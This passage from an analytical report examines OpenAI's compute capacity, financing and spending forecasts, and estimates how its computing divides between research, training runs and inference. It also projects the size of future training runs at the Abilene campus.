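OpenAI's contract with Cerebras is for inference. Cerebras's chips keep a model's parameters in memory on the chip itself, so they can produce answers very quickly, and OpenAI said it would use them for fast responses. The AMD capacity at TensorWave could be used for training or inference, and the companies have not said what OpenAI will run on it. TensorWave will spread that capacity over several sites, so the largest cluster will be well below 457 MW.

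The variety of chips also limits how much of the portfolio a single run can use, because Nvidia, AMD, Trainium, Cerebras and Broadcom systems need different software and use different networks to connect their chips. OpenAI could still use several of them in one project, for example by pre-training on Nvidia GPUs and generating reinforcement learning attempts on other systems. For pre-training, the Nvidia clusters at Oracle's sites matter much more than the portfolio's total gigawatts.

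### Promised and running capacity

OpenAI has disclosed how much power capacity its rented data centers had at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts those figures into H100-equivalents.

| End of year | Power capacity | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | Power disclosed, computing estimated |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | Power disclosed, computing estimated |
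| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million | Power disclosed, computing estimated |
| 2026 | 5–6 GW | 5–7 million | Outside forecasts from May 2026 and a calculation from them |
| 2027 | "Low double-digit" GW | Not available | OpenAI's internal forecast |

The conversion for 2025 depends on which chips OpenAI was renting, and Epoch AI's 90% range is 1.25 to 2.19 million. The figure also leaves out computing that Microsoft uses to offer OpenAI's models to its own customers, which might add about 25%.

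For 2026, the lower end of the computing range assumes that H100-equivalents grow in line with power. The upper end uses Epoch AI's expectation of another fourfold increase, which requires many newer, more efficient chips. The finished Abilene campus, with 1.02 million H100-equivalents, would have between 15% and 20% of OpenAI's computing. Its first two buildings had about 15% at the end of 2025, so the campus would grow roughly in step with OpenAI's other computing.

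OpenAI has not disclosed a power figure for 2026, but its spending offers a check. It reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 GW during the year, or 1.25 GW on average, so each gigawatt cost about $13 billion for a year. The Oracle contract works out at the same price if the $300 billion pays for 4.5 GW over five years:

$300 billion ÷ (4.5 GW × 5 years) ≈ $13 billion per gigawatt-year.

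Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. At $13 billion per gigawatt-year, that pays for an average of 3.8 GW. If capacity grew steadily from 1.9 GW in January, it would reach about 5.8 GW in December, which is within the range outsiders forecast. However, Epoch AI reports that GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026. If OpenAI had paid 30% more for everything, it would end the year with only about 4 GW. Most of its contracts probably have fixed prices, so year-end capacity is likely closer to 6 GW than to 4 GW.

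OpenAI has arranged far more capacity than that. In April 2026 it announced that it had secured more than the 10 GW it had promised for 2029, with over 3 GW added in 90 days. That total includes agreements for future capacity, since OpenAI had 1.9 GW running less than four months earlier. It signed the Ohio lease for another 8 GW in August.

The forecast for 2027 looks ambitious. OpenAI would have to add 6.5 GW in a year to grow from 5.5 GW to, say, 12 GW. The first three Shackelford buildings would supply 0.4 GW, all of TensorWave's capacity would add nearly 0.5 GW, and the whole Milam County campus would add at most 1.2 GW. At least 4 GW would therefore have to come from Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave, Google or sites that OpenAI has not named.

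Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI was discussing whether to revise its expectations for 2027, after candidates who favor restrictions on data centers won US elections.

### From $1.4 trillion to $856 billion

In February 2026 OpenAI began telling investors that it would spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, less than half its earlier figure of $1.4 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). The forecast then rose. Parekh (2026), in a newsletter, gives $665 billion for earlier in the year and roughly $750 billion by September. Stan (2026) reports a still higher figure, about $856 billion, from a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal. That figure covers "infrastructure" as well as computing, so part of the increase may come from a broader definition.

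The dollar total shrank, but OpenAI repeated its plan for 30 GW to investors in April, according to Parekh. The earlier and later dollar totals probably measure different things. The $1.4 trillion works out to $47 billion per gigawatt, roughly the full cost of building and equipping a data center of that size. The later totals cover only what OpenAI itself would spend by 2030. For a campus that opens in 2029 on a 20-year lease, they would include a year or two of rent.

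The price per gigawatt-year can be used to test which total fits the plan. Suppose OpenAI's capacity is 5.5 GW at the end of 2026 and 12 GW a year later, and then grows evenly to 30 GW at the end of 2030. It would use about 75 gigawatt-years from 2026 through 2030. At $13 billion each, these would cost around $980 billion, about 15% more than the July figure. The $600 billion from February would pay for only 46 gigawatt-years, so either OpenAI expected prices to fall a lot or its February plan had less capacity in the later years.

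### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

Critics have called several of these deals circular because suppliers give OpenAI money or credit that helps it buy their products. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told NBC in October 2025 that such "related-party transactions" were the unhealthy part of the AI industry and could artificially raise company valuations. Nvidia's investment in OpenAI is one example, and AMD's warrant works similarly.

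The largest lease guarantee is now in Ohio, where Nvidia is backing part of OpenAI's lease with the developer SB Energy. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI leaves and no other tenant can be found. If SB Energy then has to sell the site, Nvidia would pay any shortfall in the site's value, up to $105 billion, according to Deutscher. Nvidia's shares fell 5% after reports of an earlier proposal for $250 billion.

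The guarantee takes effect in phases as buildings open between 2028 and 2030, and Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays rent. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) puts the maximum for all of Nvidia's guarantees to its partners at $118 billion, including the $105 billion for Ohio. Nvidia does not currently owe any of this money.

Nvidia denies that the arrangement is circular. It argues in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that OpenAI will pay the lease and that another customer could take over the site if OpenAI left. The second point is reasonable while GPUs are scarce, but OpenAI would be most likely to leave if demand for AI computing had fallen, when other tenants would also be hard to find.

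The guarantee also helps Nvidia sell chips. Nvidia expects $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue from each generation of its hardware in the first 4.25 GW. It says frontier AI companies are growing faster than their "balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support", which implies that OpenAI could not easily have obtained the site by itself. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord, in which OpenAI already owns shares.

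OpenAI has limited its financial risk in Ohio by agreeing to pay only for completed capacity. If construction were delayed, SB Energy would lose money before OpenAI did, but OpenAI would still lack the computing capacity.

### Oracle's borrowing

Oracle has taken a more immediate risk, because it has to buy GPUs before OpenAI can pay to use them. In early November 2026, Oracle raised $20 billion, about half in shares and half in debt (Faisal, 2026, *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded*). Investors had spent weeks questioning whether it could afford the buildings and equipment.

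On November 20, Oracle announced that it had all the funding it needed to fulfill the OpenAI contract, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). The funding included vendor financing, in which suppliers lend a customer money or let it pay later. Oracle also said any future media reports to the contrary would be "incorrect and wrong". Its shares rose as much as 3.3% after hours.

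If the announcement is correct, Oracle can pay for its side of the contract, and OpenAI's next sites are less likely to stall for lack of money. It does not show that OpenAI can pay $60 billion a year once those sites open. Microsoft's investors have a similar worry. Microsoft's market value fell by $360 billion in the week it disclosed how much of its backlog came from OpenAI, though investors were also reacting to its high spending on AI.

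### Can OpenAI pay?

OpenAI expected about $36 billion of revenue in 2026, less than the $50 billion it planned to spend on computing alone. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

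The July presentation forecasts $350 billion of revenue in 2030. Revenue would have to grow by 77% a year for four years to reach that from $36 billion. At that steady rate, revenue would total about $760 billion from 2026 to 2030, almost $100 billion less than the $856 billion for computing and infrastructure, before paying for staff or anything else. OpenAI expects to use up $278 billion of cash over the period, down from the $305 billion it expected in May, even though planned spending has risen. Stan attributes the lower figure to partners that finance much of the construction.

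OpenAI tells its critics that demand exceeds supply. In April it described a cycle in which more computing leads to better models, more use and more revenue, which pays for more computing. Brockman went further in Goldman's article, saying that with ten times as much computing OpenAI might not have ten times the revenue, "but I don't think we would be that far."

The figures for 2026 partly support him. Spending on computing roughly tripled, from $16 billion to $50 billion, and revenue grew from about $13 billion to $36 billion, or 2.8 times. The increase in GPU rental prices is also independent evidence of a shortage. But OpenAI reportedly missed its target of 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI is 'strongly positioned,' says Wedbush's Dan Ives*). Revenue is also growing slightly more slowly than computing costs, so the gap between them widens in dollars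 each year.

The plan becomes much harder to finance in 2027. If OpenAI grows from 5.5 to 12 GW, it will use almost 9 GW on average and spend about $114 billion on computing, more than twice as much as in 2026. Revenue would reach $64 billion if it grew 77%. OpenAI would have to borrow or raise at least $50 billion, persuade suppliers to accept later payment, or take less computing than it has forecast.

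## How OpenAI divides its computing between research, training and users

OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, both to develop new models and to run finished ones for around a billion users (inference). Research compute covers all development, from small experiments to the final training run of a model like Astra. OpenAI has not published how it divides its computing between research and inference, but outsiders have estimated the split from investor documents, leaked accounts and revenue figures.

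| Period | Total | Research compute | Inference | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | About $5 billion | About $2 billion | Epoch AI's estimate from press reports |
| 2025 | About $16 billion | Half to two-thirds | A third to half | Press reports and audited accounts, which disagree |
| 2026 | About $50 billion, planned | $27–32 billion | $18–23 billion | Total disclosed in testimony, split calculated from revenue |
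| Through 2030 | $665 billion | Nearly $440 billion | About $225 billion | OpenAI's forecast from February 2026, according to press reports |

### The investor documents from 2024

The 2024 figures come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September of that year. The Information and The New York Times reported that OpenAI was spending $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. Another $1 billion was for "research compute", which OpenAI was amortizing, or spreading across several years of accounts. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI was spreading the cost over two years, so the actual bill for 2024 would have been $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes "training" from "research", so Epoch AI added the two together to get $5 billion.

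The documents included projections for the last three months of 2024, but later evidence supports their figures. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), published in June 2026, reports figures from OpenAI's audited accounts. For 2024, they show $7.81 billion for research and development and $2.65 billion for cost of revenue, which is what a company spends to deliver its products. Both categories normally include other costs, such as researchers' salaries, so these totals are consistent with $5 billion of research compute and $1.8 billion of inference.

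### How Epoch AI arrived at 10%

Epoch AI estimates that about $500 million of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released, and that the rest went to experiments and other research. The often-quoted figure of 10% comes from this estimate, though Denain and Wu give it more exactly as 9.6%.

Epoch AI started by listing the models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and March 2025, including GPT-4o, the first "o-series" reasoning models, the video generator Sora Turbo and GPT-4.5. The window runs a few months late because models usually come out some time after OpenAI pays to train them.

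GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the cost. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. With values near the middle of each range, the run cost

65,000 GPUs × 125 days × 24 hours × $2 ≈ $390 million.

For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the compute in FLOP and converted it to dollars. It put GPT-4o at 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost between $16 million and $80 million on H100s running at 35% of their peak 16-bit speed and priced at $2 per GPU-hour. The reasoning models added much less, because Epoch AI assumed that each took between 1% and 30% of the compute of the model it was built on.

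The 10% share therefore depends heavily on one training run that OpenAI has never described in detail. GPT-4.5 would have cost $130 million, or 3% of research compute, with the lowest value in all three ranges, and $1.2 billion, or 24%, with the highest. All three are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but a true share of 6% or 15% would not be surprising. The assumption about amortization matters less. If OpenAI was spreading the $1 billion charge over three years instead of two, total research compute would be $6 billion and the share would be about 8%.

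The 10% is also a share of spending, and the share of FLOP may be quite different. Experiments use GPUs less efficiently than final runs, and if they achieved half the utilization, 10% of the money would buy

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 18%

of the arithmetic. The difference could also go the other way. A final run with a lot of reinforcement learning has low utilization itself, and if it achieved only half as much as the experiments, its share of the arithmetic would be about 5%.

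### The check against MiniMax and Z.ai

Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on research compute. They also publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate the size of their training runs better than they can for OpenAI. Denain and Wu used a procedure similar to the one for OpenAI and found that final training runs took 22.6% of research compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

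MiniMax's higher share comes partly from its Hailuo video models, whose training compute is hard to estimate. Denain and Wu estimate that training one of them, Hailuo 02, cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the Hailuo experiments. Z.ai's 12.3% may be too high because the company disclosed only what it paid outside suppliers for computing, not the cost of its own hardware.

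The comparison makes it less likely that the OpenAI result was a fluke of one year or one set of documents. But it covers only three companies, and the other two are far smaller. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute and Z.ai spent $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion. Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked elsewhere. Their final runs should therefore take a larger share of research compute, which is true of MiniMax but not Z.ai. All three estimates assume a GPU-hour cost between $1.50 and $3, so an error in that range would affect all of them. Assumptions about utilization mainly affect the estimates for the two Chinese companies, because Epoch AI calculated the cost of GPT-4.5 from the number of GPUs and the length of the run.

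All of this evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, and nobody has published an equivalent figure for OpenAI since. The share could have changed a lot, because reinforcement learning has grown and OpenAI now releases models more often.

### Was 2025 an even split?

Epoch AI concludes from press reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing "roughly evenly" between research and inference. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing that year, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so each half would be about $8 billion.

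The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* supports this, reporting that inference costs quadrupled in 2025. Four times $1.8 billion is $7.2 billion, or 44% of the total. The article also puts OpenAI's adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, at 33%. On revenue of $13.07 billion, that implies serving costs of about $8.8 billion, or 54% of the total.

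The audited accounts suggest a larger share for research. According to Zitron, Microsoft charged OpenAI $10.59 billion for research and development in 2025 and $6.05 billion for cost of revenue. Research is 64% of the combined amount. OpenAI put another $527 million of Microsoft's charges under sales and marketing, which could be the cost of serving free ChatGPT users. Counting all of that as inference would lower the research share to 62%.

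Microsoft was OpenAI's largest supplier in 2025 but not its only one, and other suppliers may have done more of the serving. Microsoft's charges to OpenAI add up to $17.2 billion, more than the reported total for all cloud computing, so either some of that money paid for something else or the reported total is too low. The accounts are more reliable than press reports, but their categories don't correspond exactly to research compute and inference. A range of half to two-thirds for research covers both sources.

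These figures probably leave out the GPUs on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. If those GPUs add 25% to the fleet, and OpenAI splits its own computing evenly between inference and other work, inference would take 60% of all the computing used for its models. OpenAI can't move Microsoft's GPUs to research, though, so they have little effect on the size of its training runs.

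Anthropic's split was similar in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference, so research accounted for 60%. Research accounted for about 80% at MiniMax and about 95% at Z.ai, both of which have far fewer paying customers.

### The 2026 budget and the forecast to 2030

Brockman gave the $50 billion figure for 2026 in court on May 5, while testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the company had spent about $30 million on computing in 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). He gave no split between research and inference, and OpenAI has not published one since.

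OpenAI expects about $35 billion in revenue for 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. Inference cost about half of OpenAI's revenue in 2024, and serving costs were 67% of revenue in 2025 by the adjusted measure. If the 2026 share falls between those two, inference will cost roughly $18–23 billion, or 35–47% of the budget, leaving $27–32 billion for research compute.

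The inference share may be near the top of that range, because OpenAI cut its prices during the year. The total is also uncertain. Dina reports that spending sped up in the second half of 2026 and that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash, about 80% more than it had forecast. Some of the extra cash probably paid for computing.

In February 2026, OpenAI forecast that it would spend $665 billion on training and running its models through 2030. Nearly $440 billion of that, or 66%, would go to training, according to The Decoder. So OpenAI expected research to receive at least as large a share as it had in 2025.

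That forecast is out of date. The July presentation that Stan described raised the total for computing and infrastructure to $856 billion but apparently gave no split. If OpenAI left the training figure at $440 billion and put the whole increase into serving users and infrastructure, training's share would fall to 51%.

### How a huge run can be a small share of the year

A run on 100,000 GPUs sounds like more than a few percent of a company's computing, and while the run lasts, it is. By Epoch AI's conversion, Astra's GPUs were equivalent to 253,000 H100s. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's whole fleet was equivalent to 1.74 million:

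253,000 ÷ 1,743,000 ≈ 15%.

OpenAI pays for its fleet all year, but a run lasts only part of it. If Astra's run took 90 days, its share of a year's capacity was

15% × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ 3.6%.

This calculation assumes exactly 100,000 GPUs, all working on Astra for exactly 90 days, and a fleet that stayed at its size from the end of 2025. Given Epoch AI's range for the fleet, from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, the result could be anywhere from 2.8% to 5%.

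The assumption about the fleet is the least realistic, because OpenAI was adding capacity throughout 2026. If the fleet grew steadily to 6 million H100-equivalents by December, it averaged about 3.9 million over the year, and a 90-day run used only 1.6% of the year's capacity. A longer Astra run that began in January on 50,000 GPUs would have used 16 million GPU-days, or 2.9% of the growing fleet's capacity for the year.

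The cost in dollars is similarly small. OpenAI seems to pay about $13 billion per gigawatt-year, and a GB200 GPU at Abilene needs about 2.06 kilowatts of IT power. That works out at roughly $27,000 per GPU per year, or $3 an hour, so a 90-day run cost about

100,000 × 90 × 24 × $3 ≈ $650 million.

This is 1.3% of the planned $50 billion, or 2–2.5% of the estimated research compute. OpenAI also trained other models in 2026, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2, but even if all the final runs together cost three times as much as Astra's, they would take only 6–7% of research compute. By this estimate, Astra's final run cost about 1.7 times as much as GPT-4.5's, while the total computing budget grew more than sevenfold.

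OpenAI has published one set of figures on how it divided its research GPUs at a particular moment. On August 7, the company restricted work on Astra after early signs that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of GPUs doing reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The number doing it on other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

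A month before Astra's release, most of the GPUs in the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analyzed were being used for other models. For a 17.2% rise in the other models' GPUs to offset 85% of a 59.2% fall in Astra's, the other models must have had about 2.9 times as many GPUs as Astra beforehand. Astra-class work was therefore using about a quarter of the total, and about a tenth a week later. Its share may have been higher in early July, before OpenAI first tightened security, and the data exclude pre-training.

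### Training and serving at Abilene

When the first racks at Abilene started running in 2025, OpenAI and Crusoe said they were used for early training and inference. Neither they nor Oracle has published how much of the campus is used for each. The building dates and Astra's GPU count allow only a rough estimate. About four buildings, with 200,000 GPUs, were running in the summer of 2026. Astra used about half of those GPUs at its peak, which left around 100,000 for experiments, other training runs or serving users.

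The same racks can do all of this work. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, writes that customers can reuse Nvidia systems for training, inference and reinforcement learning as demand changes. Nvidia has an interest in making this claim, but OpenAI's experience in August supports it. Within a week of the restrictions, OpenAI had found other research uses for most of the GPUs that Astra could no longer use.

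Abilene will probably use more of its computing to answer users as it ages. Companies generally want the newest GPUs for their largest training runs, and Rubin chips should provide nearly 80% more computing per megawatt than Abilene's current GPUs. Once OpenAI has enough Rubin chips on one campus, it will have little reason to do its largest runs on older hardware. The older GPUs would still be useful for answering users, because each copy of a model needs only a small number of GPUs and doesn't have to wait for the other copies. Oracle's lease on the buildings reportedly lasts 15 years, far longer than a generation of GPUs stays at the frontier, so the site needs work other than the largest training runs for most of that time.

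Two things suggest the change will be slow. First, serving users makes little use of the network that connects GPUs across all eight Abilene buildings. Second, new chips don't necessarily go to training first. Each recent generation has improved text generation more than ordinary training, and OpenAI's February plan for 5 GW of Rubin systems gave 3 GW to inference and 2 GW to training. OpenAI could therefore use many of its first Rubin chips to serve users and keep Abilene for training until about 2028, when the Shackelford campus should become larger than Abilene.

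### Will users crowd out training?

OpenAI was already saying in November 2025 that demand for AI exceeded the supply of computing, according to Fortune (2025). If user demand grows faster than OpenAI's computing capacity, the company has to turn customers away or do less research.

The change from 2024 to 2025 partly supports this concern. Spending on inference quadrupled while spending on research grew from $5 billion to perhaps $8–10 billion, so research's share fell from about three-quarters to between half and two-thirds. But the fleet grew 4.5-fold in H100-equivalents during 2025. Three-quarters of the fleet at the end of 2024 was about 290,000 H100-equivalents, and half of it a year later was about 870,000, so research got three times as much computing despite its smaller share.

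Demand kept growing in 2026. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% from the second quarter to the third, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes to new models, price cuts and a greater focus on agents. An agent working on a programming task for an hour can use far more tokens than a chatbot answering a person's question. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the cost of computing was falling sharply but usage was growing even faster, so total spending kept rising.

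The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that inference will be a lasting expense. In his view, reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, so users get the benefit only if the company pays for more tokens on every task. A company can spread the cost of training across all its users, but it pays for inference each time someone uses the model.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but questions whether the burden will last, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In its example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve 27% of a set of difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, but the cost fell only to about a third because each token was more expensive.

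This reply works best for tasks that stay the same. If users move to harder tasks whenever a better model comes out, OpenAI keeps paying frontier prices. This seems to have happened in 2025, when inference costs quadrupled despite the efficiency gains. A newer measurement is more encouraging for training. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while their raw 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing could therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

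OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to about $105 billion in 2027, Dina reports. If inference costs stay between 50% and 67% of revenue, they will come to $53–70 billion. The plan to reach about 12 GW would cost around $114 billion that year, so inference would take roughly 46–62% of the computing budget, up from 35–47% in 2026. Research would get the remaining $44–61 billion, which is still 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as in 2026.

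On these numbers, users take a larger share without reducing the amount available for research, provided OpenAI gets the computing it has planned. If it had to serve the same customers with a total budget below about $85–97 billion, research would get less than in 2026. That could happen, since OpenAI was already discussing in November whether to revise its data center plans for 2027. Backup capacity for unexpected demand from both products and research gives it some protection. Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI was spending almost $100 billion on this capacity.

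### Reinforcement learning is largely inference

The division between training and inference is less clear than it looks in budget figures. During reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts at tasks through the same operation it uses to answer users. Budgets normally count the computing for these attempts as research because its purpose is to improve a model.

A rough calculation shows how much of the work it can be. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the model trains once on every token it writes, then writing accounts for only a quarter of the arithmetic. But GPUs write text much less efficiently than they train. Suppose they reach 5% of their peak speed while writing and 30% while training. The GPU time is then proportional to

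writing: 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40
training: 6 ÷ 0.30 = 20

so the GPUs spend two-thirds of their time on inference. If the company throws away half of the attempts before training, that rises to 80%. The real efficiencies are not public, but Denain and Wu also describe reinforcement learning as "inference-heavy".

If half of OpenAI's computing went to research, and half of the research computing were reinforcement learning, running models would take about two-thirds of OpenAI's GPU time, although only half of its budget would count as inference. Generating synthetic data would increase the two-thirds share.

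Researchers' own use of AI adds more. OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August 2026, its median researcher was using over $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth were using more than $7,000. AI agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in the research organization. If 1,000 people used an average of $2,000 a day for 250 days, the total would be $500 million a year at customers' prices, about 1% of the 2026 budget. That is small, but at the pace Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, it would grow 16-fold in four months. The growth can't continue for long, but agents inside the company could soon compete with training runs for a noticeable share of the GPUs.

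The overlap lets OpenAI use its GPUs more flexibly. GPUs that serve users during busy hours can generate reinforcement learning attempts at night, and faster inference software helps with both. The overlap doesn't solve the shortage, because a GPU can't do both jobs at once. Pre-training benefits much less, since it needs its GPUs for weeks at a time. If user demand started to take computing away from research, large pre-training runs would probably be the hardest work to fit in.

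## How large a run analysts project for 2026 and 2027

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on about a quarter of the GPUs that the finished Abilene campus can hold. Published projections for the next run range from about 10²⁷ to 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Most of that fiftyfold spread comes from different assumptions about how many GPUs the run uses, how fast each one computes and when the hardware arrives.

### A run on the whole campus

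Suppose OpenAI used all eight buildings, with 400,000 GPUs, for a single run of 90 days at 40% of the 16-bit peak:

400,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

A 120-day run would reach 4.1 × 10²⁷. At that speed, the campus would do as much arithmetic as GPT-4's training every 14 hours.

Using the 8-bit peak doubles the results to 6.2 × 10²⁷ and 8.3 × 10²⁷. As with Astra, the undoubled results are the better estimates even for 8-bit training, because the doubled ones are based on about twice the speed of Nvidia's benchmark.

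A 90-day run on the whole campus cannot finish in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings started working around November 1, so a run started then would end on January 30, 2027. OpenAI could have come close to the same amount of compute with six buildings. If it had put 300,000 GPUs on one run from September 10, when Oracle said it had delivered those buildings, the run would reach 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 31. OpenAI has not announced such a run.

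### A run on half of it

OpenAI also needs GPUs for experiments and for serving users. If those take half the campus, 200,000 GPUs remain, and the same calculation gives 1.6 × 10²⁷ to 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI doesn't publish how it divides the site, so half is an assumption, but Astra used about half of the GPUs working there in the summer of 2026.

The table compares these cases with the estimates for Astra (5 × 10²⁶) and GPT-4 (2 × 10²⁵). It also includes a slower case in which each GPU averages 405 teraFLOP per second, as in the Beam report.

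| Case | 90 to 120 days (FLOP) | Compared with Astra | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole campus, 40% of 8-bit peak | 6.2–8.3 × 10²⁷ | 12–17 times | 310–410 times |
| Whole campus, 40% of 16-bit peak | 3.1–4.1 × 10²⁷ | 6–8 times | 155–205 times |
| Half the campus, 40% of 8-bit peak | 3.1–4.1 × 10²⁷ | 6–8 times | 155–205 times |
| Half the campus, 40% of 16-bit peak | 1.6–2.1 × 10²⁷ | 3–4 times | 80–105 times |
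| Whole campus, Beam speed | 1.3–1.7 × 10²⁷ | 2.5–3.4 times | 63–84 times |
| Half the campus, Beam speed | 6.3–8.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.3–1.7 times | 31–42 times |

The ratio is six to eight, although the whole campus has only four times as many GPUs as Astra used, because the estimate for Astra allows for reinforcement learning and breakdowns, while the campus calculation assumes 40% utilization throughout. If the next run had the length and average speed per GPU implied by the Astra estimate, it would reach 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP on the whole campus and 10²⁷ on half of it.

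### Nesov's projections

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, has published the most detailed projections for Abilene. In 2025 he calculated that the campus could train a model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 16-bit precision or 10²⁸ at 8-bit. He expected 6,000 to 7,000 racks, more than the roughly 5,600 the campus holds. With 7,000 racks and a 120-day run, the formula above gives 5.2 × 10²⁷, so the larger rack count explains most of the difference.

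According to Nesov, a run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2027 would require OpenAI's revenue to keep tripling every year, investors to supply about $150 billion on the basis of that growth, and Nvidia to deliver 30,000 racks of Rubin chips, drawing 5 GW, by early 2027. He doubted that this would happen. He thought it more likely that Nvidia would deliver 0.5 to 2 GW of Rubin chips by then, and that a run of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would take place later in the year.

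Nesov's extrapolation reached $60 billion for the year to summer 2027, and OpenAI's revenue has nearly kept up, at an annualized rate of about $50 billion in November 2026. Chip deliveries have not kept pace. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in their first quarter on sale. At the $5 million per rack that Nesov assumed for a complete data center, that is 4,000 racks. Nvidia receives only part of that price, so it probably shipped more, but they went to many customers. OpenAI will not have close to 30,000 racks by early 2027.

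Epoch AI estimates in *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* that a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP on Blackwell chips would take 10 GW of power and 3.7 million GPUs, running for about 100 days at 30% utilization. That is more than nine times the 400,000 GPUs Abilene holds. Under the same assumptions, Abilene would do about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) starts from the power that a leading AI company can spare for pre-training. He assumes 300 MW for 2026 models, 1 GW for 2027 models and 3 GW for 2028 models. Training for three months at 40% of peak 8-bit throughput would then use 1.3 × 10²⁷, 6 × 10²⁷ and 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. His example of a 1 GW system is Abilene, with 800,000 "compute dies". Each GPU contains two dies, so this is the same 400,000-GPU run as in the first row of the table.

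At the speed of Nvidia's benchmark, all three totals would be about half as large. The share of computing that would go to one run is also doubtful. Nesov expects such a company to have 3–4 GW at the end of 2026, so a 1 GW run would take a quarter to a third of it. Astra's GPUs made up about 15% of OpenAI's computing capacity as it stood at the end of 2025, and perhaps 6% of the larger fleet it had by August.

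In a comment on Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Nesov suggested that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos each used about 10²⁷ FLOP. If he is right about GPT-5.5, Astra must have used more, since OpenAI calls Astra its largest run. Astra's total would then be at least twice the central estimate, though still within the estimate's range. Halving Nesov's figure to match Nvidia's benchmark removes the conflict with the central estimate.

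Another commenter questioned Nesov's assumption that about one in eight of a leading model's parameters is active, since the share in many Chinese models is closer to one in twenty. The commenter also pointed to a March 2026 presentation in which Nvidia used a "GPT-MoE" with 2 trillion parameters and the same context lengths as the GPT-5 series. The commenter guessed that those models had about 100 billion active parameters. Nesov replied that Nvidia was probably still using a mock-up of GPT-4.

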